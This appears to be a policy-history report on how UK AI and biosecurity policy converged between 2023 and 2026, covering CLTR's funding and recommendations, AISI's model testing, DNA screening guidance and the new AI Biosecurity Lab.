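One could make a similar argument about biosecurity funding. In the same 2023 round that supported CLTR, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $803,000 for SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, and $548,000 for SecureBio. The same donor therefore supported both CLTR, which was asking government to regulate DNA synthesis through screening rules, and an organisation that supplied the screening. SecureDNA is a non-profit and offers its service free, so the conflict is weaker than it would be for a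 company, but Tallinn's critics seem to have overlooked the conflict altogether.

The difference in treatment probably has more to do with the subject than with the organisations. After Covid-19, nobody could dismiss the risk of a pandemic. Parliament's security committee and the state auditor had asked for some of the same reforms as CLTR, and few people thought preparing for outbreaks took away from other public health work. In AI, experts disagreed about whether the worst danger was real, and the people warning about it had ties to the companies developing the technology.

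Peppin and colleagues did criticise work on AI and biology in a 2024 review, but they objected to the weak evidence, which would be a problem even for an adviser with no donors.

The pandemic work gave CLTR a respectable record, which may have made it more credible on AI. An official meeting CLTR for the first time to discuss AI could have seen from Cassidy Nelson's quotation in the June press release that another department trusted it. That would have been useful in 2023, when many people still thought talk of AI catastrophe was eccentric.

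GovAI shared donors and colleagues with CLTR but worked only on AI. It was also at Donelan's roundtable, and one of its researchers was a lead author of the plan that reached No 10. An AI organisation from this circle could therefore get the government's attention without a record in pandemic policy. CLTR's record in that field may have made introductions easier and criticism milder, but no official has said that it did.

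## Did AI and biosecurity policy join up inside government after the summit?

AI and biosecurity policy did join up after the Bletchley summit, though slowly and mostly inside DSIT, the science department. By July 2025 ministers counted tests of AI models among the achievements of the Biological Security Strategy, which had promised no such tests. In October 2026 they announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. These developments could mean that biology helped to bring frontier AI into national security policy in 2023, or that officials worried about AI for other reasons and then asked their weapons specialists for help. Knowing who made the connection, and when, would help to distinguish these explanations.

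### AI in the two progress reports

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) covers the strategy's first two years. In describing the risks facing the country, officials wrote one sentence about AI, saying that AI tools for science could help to discover drugs and vaccines but might also "introduce new risks of misuse". This was clearer than the strategy's warning about cyberbiosecurity, a term it did not define.

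In its list of achievements, the government said it had set up a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and had worked with companies on their own danger thresholds. The capability was evidently the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the notes cite. Officials put the work under responsible innovation, the outcome that DSIT led.

The Institute had grown out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers created through their AI policy, so officials seem to have added its tests to the biological strategy afterwards. The addition is good evidence that somebody in government saw the two subjects as connected by 2025, but it does little to show that the strategy had produced the tests.

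A year later, the UK Government devoted a separate passage to new technology in its account of risks. Officials warned that advances in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory robots were making the skills and knowledge for dangerous research easier and cheaper to obtain. They also made the earlier warning about cyberbiosecurity somewhat more specific by describing how an attacker might corrupt the biological data used to train AI or tamper with an automated laboratory.

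| | Strategy, June 2023 | Progress report, July 2025 | Progress report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from AI | "Cyberbiosecurity risk" from automated biology | New risks of misuse from AI tools for science | Easier access to skills and knowledge, corrupted data, tampering with automated laboratories |
| Action on that danger | None specific | Tests of how AI could assist misuse; policy work on AI combined with engineering biology | A second AISI report on what models can do; study of possible legislation; papers on AI for an export control group |
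| Lead body | DSIT | DSIT, which includes AISI | DSIT for most of it; the government's counter-proliferation centre for export controls |

Of these actions, only legislation could eventually place obligations on anyone outside government. In July 2026 ministers promised to "scope options to legislate" when parliamentary time allowed, partly to reduce the risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities", but gave no date. Keir Starmer's government made the promise and has since left office, so keeping it now depends on a successor.

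More departments were also using AI to defend against biological threats. The UK Health Security Agency had tools to predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people, and the Ministry of Defence's scientists were paying for AI that could help detect engineered organisms. The Cabinet Office planned to use its quarterly meetings of senior officials to check that departments' priorities reflected fast-moving technology. The government had also announced £115 million for defences against AI threats, covering biological security and autonomous AI agents, but did not say how it would divide the money.

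### The Institute's biological work

The AI Safety Institute began work under that name in November 2023 and included biology in its early tests. Its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), written by its chair, Ian Hogarth, describes tests of publicly available models in April 2024. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of companies' safeguards, and systems that act on their own. Hogarth wanted to study next whether AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could help attackers with cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons.

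The Institute had close ties to the security services by then. Its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. When it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, it had been testing models for chemical and biological dangers, with senior security officials on its board, for at least nine months.

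The biological work is much harder to find out about. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including "dual-use science", which seems to cover biology. The agenda describes the Institute's methods for cyber-attacks in detail, including more than 80 automated tests, but withholds the details for dual-use science. This secrecy is reasonable because a list of the abilities that most worry the state could help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whose analysis the Institute uses.

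The agenda names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, as one of the Institute's partners. Dstl also leads a consortium set up under the Biological Security Strategy to tell natural outbreaks from accidents and attacks. So at least one body with long experience of biological weapons works on both AI and biosecurity. The agenda doesn't describe Dstl's role at the Institute, but Dstl could supply biological expertise without a think tank's help.

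The Institute says it has hired specialists in biology, but does not name them or their previous employers. Its clearest personal link to the advisers is Jade Leung, who joined in October 2023 and had become its Chief Technology Officer by May 2024. She had been on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), but her subject was AI governance, so her appointment is little evidence that the Institute gained biosecurity expertise. The other research leaders Hogarth named, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, were not biosecurity specialists either.

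### What CLTR asked for after the summit

In March 2024, CLTR's biosecurity team turned to AI-enabled biological tools, a danger that the Institute's tests of chatbots did not cover. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote that work on the risks from general-purpose models had already begun, but that the specialised tools would probably need different measures. John Halstead made a similar case for GovAI in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, arguing that attention had gone mainly to chatbots helping novices, although some of the specialised tools could pose major risks by advancing science itself.

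Smith and colleagues thought model tests were impractical for biological tools at that stage. Instead, they wanted DSIT to review the scientific literature regularly, consult experts and use the results to decide which tools needed attention. They also wanted the Institute and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, to support research on safeguards, such as making a tool refuse to design a harmful sequence or reserving some functions for approved users. DSIT would also write voluntary guidelines for developers. Nobody yet understood the risks, or how to reduce them, well enough to draft suitable rules, so the team did not ask for regulation.

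Sophie Rose repeated that view to peers a month later. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), she praised the new Institute and said government should build the "muscle" to check regularly what models could do and how much that would help different attackers. She acknowledged that RAND and OpenAI had found that AI gave little help in planning an attack. She was concerned about the laboratory stage, where a chatbot might explain why an experiment had failed, as a senior colleague would.

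She was ready for compulsory rules on DNA orders. Companies had told CLTR that a legal duty to screen would help them, because firms that skipped the checks would no longer have lower costs and staff could more easily justify asking customers awkward questions. Piers Millett, who gave evidence beside her, now made a connection with AI that their joint response of June 2023 had not. He argued that somebody who designs a dangerous organism on a computer must still "turn that back into biology", and that the state has a better chance of stopping them at that point.

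One peer also said several witnesses had told the committee that departments often coordinated poorly. Rose replied that fast-moving technology could not be governed "in silos", although Millett thought the Cabinet Office's leadership of the 2023 strategy had improved coordination.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks between March and May 2024, with contributions from both its AI and biosecurity staff. This is the clearest case of the two teams advising the same officials together. The government's published 2025 analysis had an entry on AI, but outsiders cannot tell what CLTR changed without seeing the drafts and comments. CLTR later gave Richard Moulange responsibility for both subjects. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, introduced him in an interview as CLTR's AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager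 and as a contributor on biological risk to the *International AI Safety Report*. The Institute provided the secretariat for that report's first, interim edition.

In September 2025 CLTR used biological security as a model for AI policy in general. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises CLTR's proposals for a preparedness framework based on the British approach to biological threats. Government would anticipate incidents, prevent those it could, prepare for the rest with the AI companies, and respond quickly. These steps closely resemble the four aims of the Biological Security Strategy. CLTR also wanted a national AI Security Strategy, and cited Covid-19 as a reason to prepare for unlikely disasters.

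CLTR saw a lack of legal power as the main obstacle. The government relied largely on voluntary promises from companies, which CLTR called "imperfect and fragile". TIME reported that CLTR wanted officials to be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. These powers would cover failures of critical infrastructure as well as biological attacks, so CLTR was using biosecurity here as a model for organising government rather than as an example of what AI might do. When Gevao's article appeared, ministers had not announced the scope of their planned AI bill or a date for consultation.

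CLTR's AI team also kept working on subjects far from biology. Its recent publications, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, include two from February 2026 on losing control of AI systems.

### What the government did with the advice

| What CLTR wanted | When it asked | What the government had done by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews of the risks from AI-enabled biological tools | March 2024 | Listed none in its progress reports |
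| Research on safeguards for the tools | March 2024 | AISI had published a test of one safeguard for protein models |
| Voluntary guidelines for the tools' developers | March 2024 | Listed none, but promised to study legislation |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | April 2024 | Issued voluntary guidance and postponed a decision on making it law |
| Better oversight of research open to misuse | April 2024 | UKRI had updated its statement on such research |
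| Emergency powers over AI companies and an AI Security Strategy | September 2025 | Included neither in its 2026 progress report |

The government did not refuse any of these requests in its progress reports. It adopted the less demanding ones in some form and left those that needed new law or new powers for later. The planned study of legislation on AI-enabled biological capabilities could eventually go further than CLTR had asked in March 2024, because the team thought rules were premature at the time.

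CLTR took up part of the missing review work itself. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* mentions a project by RAND and CLTR to develop a "risk register" of AI-powered biological tools. The register could give officials much of the information CLTR had wanted them to collect. But it is only a partial substitute, because an outside body cannot demand unpublished details from developers or check a tool against secret intelligence.

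DNA screening is the best evidence that biosecurity advisers influenced policy in this period. According to the government's 2025 progress report, DSIT published its voluntary screening guidance on the recommendation of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. This was the new name of the Biosecurity Leadership Council, on which Rose and Millett were sitting in April 2024. Millett told peers that month that the council had already been advising on screening. Other members from industry and universities may have mattered as much as Rose and Millett, or more.

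The White House published its own screening framework the day before Rose and Millett gave evidence, and tied the requirement to research funding. Britain might have issued guidance anyway to keep up with the United States. DSIT also drew on the panel's discussions when it made the combination of engineering biology with AI and automation one of its priorities, so biosecurity specialists had a regular place to raise the subject.

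### A laboratory for both subjects

The AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in late October 2026, is the first British institution with both AI and biosecurity in its name. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reported that it would receive £100 million of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and that the remaining £65 million would pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. According to the government's description, republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit and will build on the Biological Security Strategy. It will start by working to detect biological threats early and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

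The new lab's first tasks are therefore to use AI against disease, whatever the cause, while AISI tests whether AI could help an attacker. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the same package included another £120 million for AISI, more than the public money for the lab.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million between them, mostly in credits for using their own models, along with access and technical support. This is useful, but the lab cannot spend credits on a competitor's model or on laboratory staff, so the headline figure overstates its freedom to choose its methods. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, are also partners. None of the four named partners is a policy organisation such as CLTR.

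*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quoted Matt Clifford welcoming the plan. Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and by then led international affairs at Anthropic, one of the companies supplying the credits. His move between these roles shows how the same people kept reappearing in this field, but he was speaking for a partner in the project, and the article did not report that he had proposed the plan.

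### Advisers or security agencies?

A rival account mainly credits the security agencies and the people who tested models, and it fits the Institute's work on chatbots well. The Taskforce already had partners working on biosecurity before the summit, and by February 2024 the Institute had publicly described the kinds of test it was developing. When CLTR's biosecurity team made its proposals in late March, it treated work on general-purpose models as already under way and concentrated on the tools it thought government was neglecting.

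The Institute's choice of subjects points the same way, though not conclusively. It tested for chemical and biological dangers together, as weapons specialists in government usually do. CLTR's biosecurity team worked on pandemics, DNA and biological misuse, and chemical weapons were not among its main subjects, so tests it designed might have covered biology alone. But companies and American researchers also commonly paired the two, and the Institute could have followed any of these groups.

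The agencies' role is also easy to overstate. No public document shows that the biological tests were proposed by the two senior officials on the advisory board or by Dstl, which was a partner. Hogarth had worried about AI-designed viruses before he had the board, and could have started the work himself.

The rival account explains less about DNA screening and specialised biological tools. People from biosecurity organisations had published proposals on these subjects, sat on DSIT's panel and explained to Parliament why AI made screening more important. The Tony Blair Institute also warned that AI tools for designing proteins could make engineered viruses deadlier, and GovAI had asked for a separate policy on such tools. Both were outside advisers too, which supports the view that ideas on these subjects came largely from outside government.

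AI and biosecurity policy probably came together in DSIT because it was responsible for both AISI and responsible innovation in biology. Ord's 2021 plan had put pandemics and AI in separate departments, with a Chief Risk Officer to connect them. The government didn't need that officer to connect AI and biology because DSIT already had a role in both. The progress reports don't show that this arrangement helped put AI on the national security agenda in 2023. DSIT had the same responsibilities then, and the strategy still contained no plan for AI-assisted weapons.
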